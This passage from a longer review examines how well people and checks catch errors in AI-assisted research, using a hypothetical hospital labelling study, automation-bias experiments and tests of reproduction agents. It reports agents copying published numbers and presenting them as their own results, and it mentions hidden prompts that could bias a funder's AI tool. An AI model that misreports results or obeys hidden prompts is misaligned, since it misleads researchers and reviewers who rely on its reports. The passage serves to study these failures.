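She also needs to go back to the notes to find the bias. If she takes the model's labels as her data, she will confirm that the rates are 18% and 12%. A doctor could label a random sample of 300 without seeing the model's answers. On average, the doctor would find 15 dizzy patients whom the model had missed, 12 on the new drug and three on the old one. This uneven split makes the paper's comparison misleading, even though an overall error rate of 5% might seem tolerable.

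Another AI agent could repeat the analysis far more cheaply than a person could, but Ding and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model share its blind spots, so they can agree because they have made the same mistake. For example, a second copy of the labelling model would probably also miss "unsteady".

### Ethics boards and journals

An ethics board reviews the study before anyone analyses the notes. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, describe three kinds of committee that oversee biomedical research. Institutional review boards protect human participants, and the other two oversee work with engineered genetic material and with animals. In the United States, the clinic study would probably go to an institutional review board, which would read the team's application, ask about consent and where the notes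 would go, and approve or reject the project.

The board could forbid the team to quote from the notes, which would protect the beekeeper if somebody enforced the rule. It is unlikely to find the other four errors, because it decides before there are any labels, code or results to examine.

A review board also relies on the application being accurate. Hosseini and colleagues warn that an AI-generated summary of drug safety data or dosing can miss or downplay risks, which could mislead the research team and then the board. They cite a preliminary review of 42 AI tools for preparing such applications, in which only five could describe what a review board does, which research it covers and what informed consent normally requires.

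Boards still have reasons to want help from AI. Hosseini and colleagues report budgets from about $295,000 to $2.5 million, and they describe a proposal by Mann and colleagues for models that would screen applications for missing information and compare new decisions with old ones. Hosseini and colleagues accept this kind of help but argue that people must always make the final decision, because ethical oversight involves value judgements. For example, a US committee that reviews work with engineered genetic material must include at least two members from the local community who have no tie to the institution. A model could summarize the application for these members, but it couldn't take their place in representing the community.

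Journals review a study after it is written up. Peer reviewers receive the manuscript, sometimes with code or data, and advise an editor, who decides whether to publish. They might notice the beekeeper, or ask for the dizziness rates at each clinic separately. They can't see the three unreported regressions, but they can ask whether the team ran any that it didn't report. The authors remain responsible for the paper's accuracy after the journal accepts it.

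### The ladder of verification signals

Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by how much confidence a pass deserves, using two criteria. The first is soundness, or whether passing guarantees that the claim is true. The second is resistance to gaming, or how hard it is for an AI system to pass without being right. The clinic study examples in this table are illustrations and not part of their ranking.

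| Rank | Kind of check | Example in the clinic study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof that a computer verifies | None, since no proof can establish that a patient felt dizzy |
| 2 | Test that runs the code | Feeding the script an age of 999 and confirming that it records the age as missing |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulation | Measuring patients' balance |
| 4 | Comparison with a cited source | Confirming that a cited trial exists and supports the claim |
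| 5 | Substitute score or trained checking model | A second model that scores how reliable each label looks |
| 6 | Expert judgement | The statistician reading the draft and finding it convincing |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or activity logs | Three copies of the agent reaching the same conclusion |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | The agent rating its own paper |

Expert judgement ranks sixth because an expert can be wrong and an AI system can influence her opinion. Good writing might persuade a reader to accept an invalid proof, but it has no effect on a proof checker. Running the code on a test input at least shows how it behaves on that input, while an expert's approval shows only that she found the work convincing. Ding and colleagues stress that they rank the checks by how independent each one is, not by the prestige or difficulty of the field.

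Ding and colleagues based the ranking on their reasoning about the literature, not on an experiment that compared the eight checks. The order of the fifth and sixth places is debatable. They say that a trained checking model can be gamed, so it isn't clear why it should rank above a human expert. They also give very different kinds of human review the same rank. Elsewhere in the survey, they count "a human with access to ground truth" as a strong check, along with executable tests and measurements. By that standard, a doctor who compares labels with notes is a much better check than a statistician who reads only the draft, even if the statistician is the more eminent scientist.

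A study can also pass a strong check on one claim and a weak check on another. For example, the clinic study's regression code might pass every test while nobody compares the labels with the notes. Ding and colleagues warn that the well-checked part of a project tends to make the rest seem more credible.

Strong checks are uncommon in the 24 systems surveyed. Nine fed their results into the next round of work, but only one of these, a materials research platform called CAMEO, used an outside measurement to decide what to do next. CAMEO predates agents built on language models. Most of the others relied on internal scores, such as a benchmark result or an automated reviewer's verdict.

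### What a real check needs

Ding and colleagues complain that developers often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person checks, what information she sees or how anyone tracks her accuracy. A reviewer needs access to the material that contains the error, the skill to recognize it, enough time, the power to refuse and a record of what she checked.

The evaluator in Wang and Wang's experiment could judge a picture well but had no access to the cause of the failure. Access would be of little use without competence. Finding all five errors in the clinic study takes a doctor who knows how her colleagues write, a statistician who knows the database, and someone who can recognize a hostile software package. One person is unlikely to have all three skills, so the hospital may need three reviewers. If they have one afternoon between them, they won't finish the sample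 of 300 notes, which takes 15 hours by itself.

The power to refuse depends partly on timing. If the hospital has already announced that the new drug causes less dizziness, the statistician may still have the formal right to withhold her signature, but using it would embarrass her employer. She is freer to refuse if her approval comes before the announcement and nobody else's bonus depends on it.

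The record is the easiest of these to neglect. Ding and colleagues point out that if a system stores only "accept" or "reject", nobody can later tell a careful approval from a rubber stamp. A useful record for the clinic study would include which notes the doctor read, how she chose them, whether she could see the model's labels and which of those labels she corrected. Someone else could then judge whether she could tell good labels from bad ones, which they couldn't infer from a signature.

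### What the rules ask for

The European Commission's guidelines for researchers, research organisations and funders, now in their third version, are not binding. The Commission wants researchers to remain ultimately responsible for their output, and it rules out AI systems as authors or co-authors.

The Commission also specifies some of what to check. It says researchers should verify every reference an AI system supplies, along with the content of its citations and summaries, since a model can cite a real paper and summarize it wrongly. This means comparing the output with its sources, which is more than reading a draft for plausibility. For automated data analysis, the Commission stresses cross-validation because outsiders can't easily see how a model reached its answer. This comes closest to independent reanalysis, but the Commission doesn't specify who should do it or how. It also doesn't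 say how many outputs to check or ask for a record of the checking.

The disclosure rules are more detailed. Researchers should report AI use that substantially affects the work, such as interpreting data or developing hypotheses, but not basic editing help. The report might include the tool's name, version and date, and the prompts and outputs where relevant. The hospital team would certainly have to disclose its labelling model. Readers could then ask how well the model performed, but they wouldn't know from the disclosure alone whether anyone had checked.

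The European Commission also wants people to keep control of outside review. Under its guidance, researchers should avoid substantial use of generative AI in peer review, and funders should not use it in judging the scientific content of proposals. The Commission's *Updated guidance on generative AI in research* describes the latest revision as targeted and technical. The additions include a warning about hidden prompts, which are instructions in a document that people can't see but an AI system may follow. An applicant could use one to get a more favourable assessment from a funder's AI tool.

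For medical journals, the main recommendations come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. In January, ICMJE (2026) added sections on AI and on authors' access to data. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, people are ultimately responsible for reviewing AI-assisted content and ensuring its accuracy. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* tells authors to review and edit such content carefully because it can be "incorrect, incomplete, or biased". It also excludes chatbots from authorship. These passages require authors to read the output, but a team could comply without anyone opening the code.

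The new section on data access could have more effect on the clinic study, although it isn't specifically about AI. ICMJE (2026) recommends that all authors be able to review the data behind a study's results, though not that they actually do so. When academic and non-academic institutions collaborate, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to participate in the analysis. Editors may ask which authors did so. The effect on the clinic study largely depends on what counts as the data. An author who opens only the table of labels will find the same 18% and 12%, but one who reads the notes could discover the missing cases.

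Unlike these guidelines and recommendations, the EU's AI Act is binding law. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but the Act exempts systems made solely for research. An agent that a university builds only to run experiments would probably be exempt. A commercial language model that people also use to write emails was not made solely for research, so the exemption may not cover the hospital's labelling model.

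Ding and colleagues' reporting checklist has no official force, but it is more specific about what an outside reviewer should receive. A link to the code should come with the software environment, scripts and data needed to repeat the result. A record of a run should include the random seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs. Developers should also report how many attempts they made and how they chose among them, so the hospital team would have to disclose all four regressions. But the checklist was designed for agents in computational research, and none of its eight items requires anyone to compare an AI system's labels with the original documents, so the hospital team could satisfy all eight and still report that the new drug causes less dizziness.

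## Why reviewers miss errors

A doctor who reviews the clinic study's labels would miss some wrong ones, and would probably change some right ones by mistake, even if she had the notes, the skill, enough time and the power to overrule the model. Her review improves the data only if she corrects more labels than she makes wrong.

### The break-even point

Whether she does depends on three numbers. The error rate, p, is the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, d, is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. If she fixes every error she finds, review helps only when

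p × d > (1 − p) × f

The left side is the share of all outputs that she fixes, and the right side is the share that she spoils.

The labelling model in the clinic study gets 5% of its labels wrong. A worse model might get 10% wrong, so that 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong and 9,000 are right. A doctor who reviews all of them with a false alarm rate of 3% makes 270 correct labels wrong. If her catch rate is 36.7%, she also fixes 367 errors, so her 500 hours of reading reduce the number of wrong labels only from 1,000 to 903. If her catch rate is 20.6%, she fixes only 206 errors and the total rises to 1,064, so the hospital would have had better data without her review.

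At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer has to catch more than 27% of the errors to fix more than she introduces. At the original model's 5%, she has to catch more than 57%, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct labels she could wrongly change. The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is too simple when some do much more harm than others. For example, leaving one patient's name in a published paper is worse than deleting ten harmless sentences.

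The 3% false alarm rate is an assumption, and the two catch rates come from tasks that have little to do with clinic notes, so the totals only illustrate the formula. But the difference between the catch rates matters, because the people with the lower rate had help from an AI.

### How AI help can hide errors

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets. Some questions were factual, while others asked whether a chatbot was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and AI models make mistakes. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

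Some groups worked without help, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short reason. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the groups without help were right 36.7% of the time and the groups with help 20.6%. In another form of help, Google's Gemini broke each question into parts and suggested answers to most of the parts. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 36.2% without this help and 21.8% with it.

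Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help and 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions, because the groups with help did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. Out of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet answered about 653 correctly and 347 incorrectly:

| | Right answers without help | Right answers with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 653 questions that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
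| 347 questions that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 questions | 625 | 617 |

The groups with help gained 48 right answers and lost 56, so the bottom row shows almost no net effect. But a reviewer is useful only on the questions in the middle row, since agreeing with a correct answer changes nothing.

The same data show that the break-even point is a practical problem. Replacing every Sonnet answer with one from an unaided group would have corrected an error on 12.7% of the questions and introduced an error on 15.5%, lowering accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%.

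The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is weaker evidence about reviewers than it looks. The people without help never saw an AI answer, so they weren't checking anyone's work. Each condition had different participants, and Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned them at random. They also scored participants against the answers Sonnet gave on its own, which weren't always the suggestions participants saw. The fall is consistent with AI help making people repeat the AI system's mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the help was the cause. The participants also weren't specialists. A doctor would probably recognize dizziness in a clinic note more often than the participants recognized a lying chatbot, but she might still catch a smaller share of errors if she saw the model's label first.

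### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence, or despite having evidence against it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe what they consider a broader habit, "cognitive surrender", in which people stop reasoning and adopt an AI system's answer as their own. They tested it in three experiments with 1,372 participants.

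The participants answered seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chat assistant. Without telling participants, the researchers had set up the assistant to give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was accurate, but when it was wrong they got 31.5% right, which was worse than working alone.

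Participants consulted the assistant on about half of the puzzles, and when its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure may exaggerate how readily people in general follow wrong answers, because the participants who asked for help may have been the ones who were stuck. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% doesn't have this problem, because it includes everyone who could have asked.

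People with the assistant were also more confident on average (77.0%) than people working alone (65.3%), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she has checked carefully.

Shaw and Nave's other experiments tested whether time pressure, or payment combined with feedback, changes this. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy, but they found no reliable evidence that it made people worse at telling good advice from bad. When participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right, they still followed most of the wrong advice, but they rejected 42.3% of it, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

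Reviewers can also reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. In another 7.1% of cases, they rejected its answer and gave a different wrong one. The break-even formula counts every error a reviewer finds as fixed, so it slightly overestimates her performance.

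Wharton Executive Education (2026) says these findings have significant implications for anyone who manages people. For managers of scientists, the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. A statistician might resist wrong advice better than the participants did, because they were not experts solving problems in their own field, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test resisted it better. But each puzzle contained everything needed to solve it. To question a label in the clinic study, the statistician would have to find and read the note, which makes accepting the label even more tempting.

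DHInsights describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which medical professionals judged a treatment for a fictitious disease. An AI system had wrongly classified the patients as more or less sensitive to the treatment. Even when the results contradicted the classification, the professionals tended to trust it over their own analysis. The hospital team's task is similar, since they would also be reviewing results for groups of patients alongside an AI system's predictions.

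Knowing that a system makes mistakes doesn't seem to protect reviewers enough. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with help from a biased AI system. Afterwards, 93% of those warned about errors said they had noticed some, as did 81.6% of those not warned. Participants were answering a direct question about errors, so these figures may overstate what they noticed at the time. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to rate the AI system as more helpful. A reviewer who truthfully reports finding mistakes can still have missed most of them.

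### A machine's mistake and a colleague's

Reviewers might treat any draft this way, whoever wrote it. To test whether believing that an AI wrote it makes a difference, an experiment has to show people the same mistake and change only who they are told made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes such an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says they wanted to test the standard reassurance that a human will check the AI's work.

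Goulas and colleagues showed each teacher one student exercise with five answers and a list of which were correct. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a colleague or an AI system. For some teachers, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2, so the suggested mark was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

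Goulas and colleagues found that when a suggested mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from an AI system (about 1.59 points away on average) than if they thought it came from a colleague (about 1.39 points). These averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The paper reports a 22% difference, which is based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the study found no significant difference between the two sources.

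In both groups, the suggestion itself may have mattered more than its source. The harsh mark was three points too low. Teachers who thought a colleague had given it were off by almost one and a half points on average, even though they had a list showing which answers were correct. Believing that the mark came from an AI system added at most a few tenths of a point to that error.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI system was. This explanation is uncertain because the teachers rated the system after marking the exercise, so they could have been justifying a decision they had already made. On average, they also rated the AI system well below the colleague, which makes it odd that they deferred to it more. The main comparison doesn't depend on this explanation, because each teacher was randomly assigned a source.

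The teachers were trained professionals doing a familiar task, so this result probably applies to scientists better than the puzzle experiments do. Younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers deferred most, and many researchers who use AI agents fit that description. But each teacher marked only one exercise in an online survey, and no real student's grade depended on it, so they had less reason to be careful than a scientist whose name will be on the paper.

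It is also unclear what a harsh mistake would look like in research. One possibility is an agent that excludes too many patients because their records are incomplete. Strict exclusions can look rigorous, and a statistician might question them less than she would question a decision to keep every patient. Goulas and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

### Rare errors

A reviewer may also pay less attention when errors are rare. After 80 correct labels in a row, the doctor has learned that reading the note almost never changes anything, so she may skim the next one. Shi and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 work on automation complacency, in which people with a heavy workload monitor a machine least well when they trust it most.

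The recent experiments on AI help provide little evidence on whether people pay less attention when errors are rare, because the errors in them were common. About half of the assistant's answers were wrong in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, about a third of Sonnet's were wrong in the work by Shi and colleagues, and every teacher saw a wrong mark. People still missed some of these errors. If rarity does reduce attention, the same people would catch a smaller share of the errors in a good model's output, where errors are rarer.

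When errors are rare, even a reviewer whose attention never slips can do more harm than good. Suppose the labelling model improved until only 100 of its 10,000 labels were wrong. With a false alarm rate of 3%, the doctor would change 297 of the 9,900 correct labels to wrong ones. Even if she caught all 100 errors, the data would end up with about three times as many wrong labels as before. Her review would improve the data only if her false alarm rate were below about 1%. As an AI system improves, its reviewer needs a lower false alarm rate to avoid doing harm.

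This arithmetic applies to trained scientists too, though their training should help them raise fewer false alarms. False alarms also do less harm if scientists flag a suspicious label for a second look instead of changing it immediately.

### Explanations and confidence scores

A model's explanation helps a reviewer find mistakes only if she can use it to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a language model can write a plausible reason for either. Suppose the model reads a patient's note that mentions "room spinning" and labels dizziness as absent, explaining that the symptoms came from an ear infection. A tired reviewer might accept this without remembering that ear infections can cause dizziness.

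Shi and colleagues cite earlier studies, including Bansal et al. (2021), as evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. They tried to prevent this in their own experiment by giving reasons for all of Sonnet's candidate answers, showing the answers in random order and hiding Sonnet's confidence in each. But on the questions about lying chatbots, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Picking at random from three answers would have been right a third of the time.

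People could not see which answer was Sonnet's favourite, so they were not deferring to its ranking. Sonnet may have written the most persuasive reason for its favourite, or people may have found the same wrong answer attractive without persuasion. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because nobody saw the candidate answers without the reasons.

Confidence scores can also help the doctor choose which labels to check, but checking only those with low confidence would miss many mistakes. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models, using a rule to choose between the human answer and the AI answer. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was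 on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

In the clinic study, the labelling model might label a patient who felt "unsteady" as not dizzy and give that label the highest confidence score. A doctor who checked only the notes with uncertain labels would miss the error. She might judge an explanation in her own field better than the participants judged Sonnet's, but her expertise can't help with a note she doesn't read.

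### When AI help works

All these aids are meant to produce appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In most experiments, they at least help people accept correct answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions from nine datasets. They then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%.

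Most of that gain came from questions on which the model's suggestions were right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Shi and colleagues found a large fall in accuracy on such questions, so the two papers disagree about whether AI help makes people worse at correcting an AI system. Xu and colleagues tested help on only 122 questions, all difficult for the model, and people working alone already did badly on them. Neither paper found that help made people reliably better at catching the AI system's errors.

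The results also depend heavily on the task. On a dataset about when groups should be treated differently, both forms of help that Shi and colleagues tested raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. On a dataset of factual questions that call for a web search, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions. This version of Sonnet could not search the web. People who saw its answers may have searched less themselves, although Shi and colleagues didn't record whether anyone searched.

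Xu and colleagues found similar variation when the model divided questions into smaller parts and left the uncertain ones to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages of text but did not change on detecting deception. They suggest that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI system in it was being deceptive. A research agent could make the same mistake with a reviewer's checklist. If it asked the statistician to confirm the sample size, the drug names and the regression formula, she could answer every question correctly without considering whether the labels were biased.

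People can also trust an AI system too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient's circumstances did. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which is a mistake when both come from the same image. If the radiologist and the AI system notice the same ambiguous shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be.

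This finding can be consistent with the mammogram experiment that Zenil and colleagues cite, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions, because radiologists could give AI predictions too little weight on average and still follow particular wrong ones. A reviewer who relies too little on AI may still miss its errors, because she may be rejecting correct predictions instead. Telling the hospital's statistician to be more sceptical could therefore raise both her catch rate and her false alarm rate, and by the break-even formula, this might leave the data no better.

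Human judgement is still a useful check. Shi and colleagues found that the two models shared more mistakes with each other than either did with people. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or an unaided group would have got 78.0% of the questions right, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Xu and colleagues found less to gain, since people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. In both studies, the difficulty is knowing when to believe the person over the model.

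Trained scientists may be better at this in their own fields, but puzzles, school exercises and online questions can't show whether they are. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because its teams had to assess whether published social science results were reproducible.

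## Experiments on catching errors in analyses and papers

Nobody can measure a reviewer's catch rate on an ordinary paper, because nobody knows how many errors it contains. Brodeur and colleagues therefore chose published studies in which they had already found coding errors. They had not yet made the errors public, so the participating researchers could not look them up.

### Human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams

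The experiment took place at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. The 288 participants ranged from master's students to professors. The organisers randomly sorted them into 103 teams of about three people, then randomly assigned each team one of three ways of working. The 33 human-only teams could not use any AI tool, while the 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT without limit. The 35 AI-led teams had to have ChatGPT do the work with minimal guidance. Their members could not look at the article, data or code themselves, but they could upload the files to ChatGPT, ask it questions and run the code it wrote.

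Every team received an article from a leading social science journal, along with its data and code. The team had seven hours to reproduce a few of the article's results, list any coding errors and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds under a reasonable change of method. Reproducing a result meant running the original code on the original data and getting the published numbers, so a team could do it without noticing that the code was wrong.

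The organisers classed an error as major if it could in theory affect the claim the team was testing, for example by changing one of the variables in the regression. Reading 999 as an age in the clinic study would be a major error. Minor errors were easy to fix and did not affect the claim. An older commentary, *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, shows that the effect of an error can depend heavily on where it occurs. Misprinting 1.07 as 1.70 rarely affects anything else when the number is a chi-square statistic, which summarises the result of a significance test, but in a relative risk it turns a 7% increase in risk into a 70% increase.

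| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Average major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Average minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Human-only and AI-assisted teams were about equally good at reproducing results, but human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors. After adjusting for event, team size and experience, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors than human-only teams, and AI-led teams found 1.34 fewer. Both gaps are statistically significant, but the differences in minor errors are not.

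### What the human-only teams missed

Even the best teams missed most of the errors. On average, teams missed 85% of those the organisers already knew about. The adjusted estimates imply miss rates of about 78% for human-only teams, 82% for AI-assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams.

The catch rates of human-only and AI-assisted teams differ by only four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, so the case against AI assistance is weaker than the count of major errors suggests. The two measures can differ because the catch rate covers only errors the organisers already knew about, while teams could also report others. AI-assisted teams also found slightly more minor errors, which would narrow the gap in catch rates if the known errors included minor ones.

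The results also varied widely within each group. Human-only teams found an average of 1.7 major errors, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, so a few teams probably found many while others found none. Human-only teams that worked in the statistical program Stata found significantly more major errors than every other group. Each event used one study written in Stata and another written in the language R, so the difference may come from the particular studies. Perhaps the errors in the Stata studies were easier for an experienced person to spot.

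Automation bias is one possible reason why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. Another is lower effort, since every participant became a co-author of the paper however well their team did. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that skilled programmers may have tried harder in human-only teams, while members of the other teams may have left part of the responsibility to the AI. Among AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT more prompts found more errors, although this difference was not statistically significant either. If using ChatGPT had made people careless, its heaviest users might have found the fewest.

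In focus groups the following April, members of AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped things up. The recorded times don't support this, since AI-assisted teams took an average of 11 minutes longer than human-only teams, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also said they had used ChatGPT for small jobs such as finding files and writing routine code, and that subtle errors still required human expertise. They already knew the experiment's main results, which may have influenced their accounts.

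False alarms were less of a problem than missed errors. Teams reported an average of 0.68 false alarms, and Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference in this number between the three groups. AI-led teams did badly mainly because they found so few errors.

### Why the AI-led result is a lower bound

The AI-assisted and AI-led teams mainly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main models for most of 2024. A preliminary version of *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025) mentions that o1-preview, a model designed for longer reasoning, became available during the later events. It could not process files, so it was of little use to AI-led teams.

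AI-led teams were also handicapped by having to start with ChatGPT's built-in tool for running Python code, although the studies used Stata or R. When the Python tool failed, they could run Stata or R code on their own computers, but only if ChatGPT had written it. Some of their failures therefore probably came from the difficulty of translating an analysis from one programming language to another.

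Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% reproduction rate a lower bound because a system built for the job could use better prompts and try several approaches at once. They add that reproducing a study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals. An unreliable automated check could still be useful where nobody would otherwise pay for a check.

This argument is convincing for reproduction, where an agent can keep trying until the code runs. It's less clear that error detection would improve as much, because the agent gets an error message when code fails to run but no comparable signal when a working script defines a variable incorrectly.

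### Newer agents and reproduction

Coding agents have since become much better at reproduction. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers. For each task, an agent received the data and code, with the paper's title and authors' names removed, and had to produce a particular number or describe a particular figure without help. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, compared with about 36% for Codex.

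Much of Claude Code's advantage came from getting the code to run. Old research code often contains file paths that exist only on the author's computer or calls software packages that have since changed. Claude Code solved every such problem, while Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks.

The percentages aren't directly comparable with the 37% from 2024, because the papers and the definition of success were different. Alizadeh and colleagues also kept only results they could reproduce by hand three times in a row, apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. But the improvement is so large that these differences probably don't explain it. For running existing code, the lower bound was far below what agents can do now.

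Alizadeh and colleagues did not test whether the agents could find coding errors. An agent earned full marks by running the code faithfully and reporting the result, even if the code was wrong.

The ten impossible tasks come closest to testing judgement, because the agent had to recognise that the data or code was missing and say so. Both agents always did this when they had only the data and code. When the researchers also gave them the published paper, Claude Code's success rate fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper and present it as their own result.

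The researchers also tried a more suggestive instruction, telling the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. Codex's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell from 90% to 60%. Claude Code's was 70%, slightly above its score with the paper alone, so the instruction doesn't seem to have lowered its accuracy further. Ten tasks with three runs each are too few for precise estimates, but they are enough to show that an agent checking a study shouldn't see the published results before it reports its own.

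*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that writes new code from a paper's description of its methods, which could expose errors that rerunning the old code would repeat. The prototype then compares its output with the published table and revises its code until a language model scores the match at 95 out of 100 or higher, or until the prototype reaches its limit on attempts. If the published table were wrong, the prototype might therefore keep revising until it made the same mistake. It does record discrepancies along the way, and a person who read those records might notice that an earlier version was correct. Kubota and colleagues demonstrated the prototype on one sociology paper, so the share of errors it catches is unknown.

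### When agents do the whole project

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a broader task than reproducing a known number. It gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. The agents could not find the answers online because the papers were unpublished. Researchers who had written those papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results.

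Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault for them. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed project members beforehand, and nearly all of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

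The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They objected to poorly justified data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence and unclear writing. One agent had tested a few possible signals, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had similar weaknesses.

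The agents had access to AI reviews throughout, and these reviews identified many of the same faults. In the persona project, the human reviewer complained that the agent appeared to have hand-picked the traits it studied, and the agent's own final review had also described them as hand-picked. But the AI reviews listed serious faults beside many trivial ones. The agents did not recognise which faults required a new approach, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

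The experiment does not show that the AI reviewers were good judges. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. That was right for these papers, but, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

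The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, they may have preferred their own approach to the question, and they were co-authors of the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Two papers are also a very small sample. Some of the faults in the papers and the agents' work are matters of fact, however. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

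### Planted errors and human peer reviewers

Peer reviewers usually have only a paper's text to work from. To measure which errors they catch, researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and sent them out for review.

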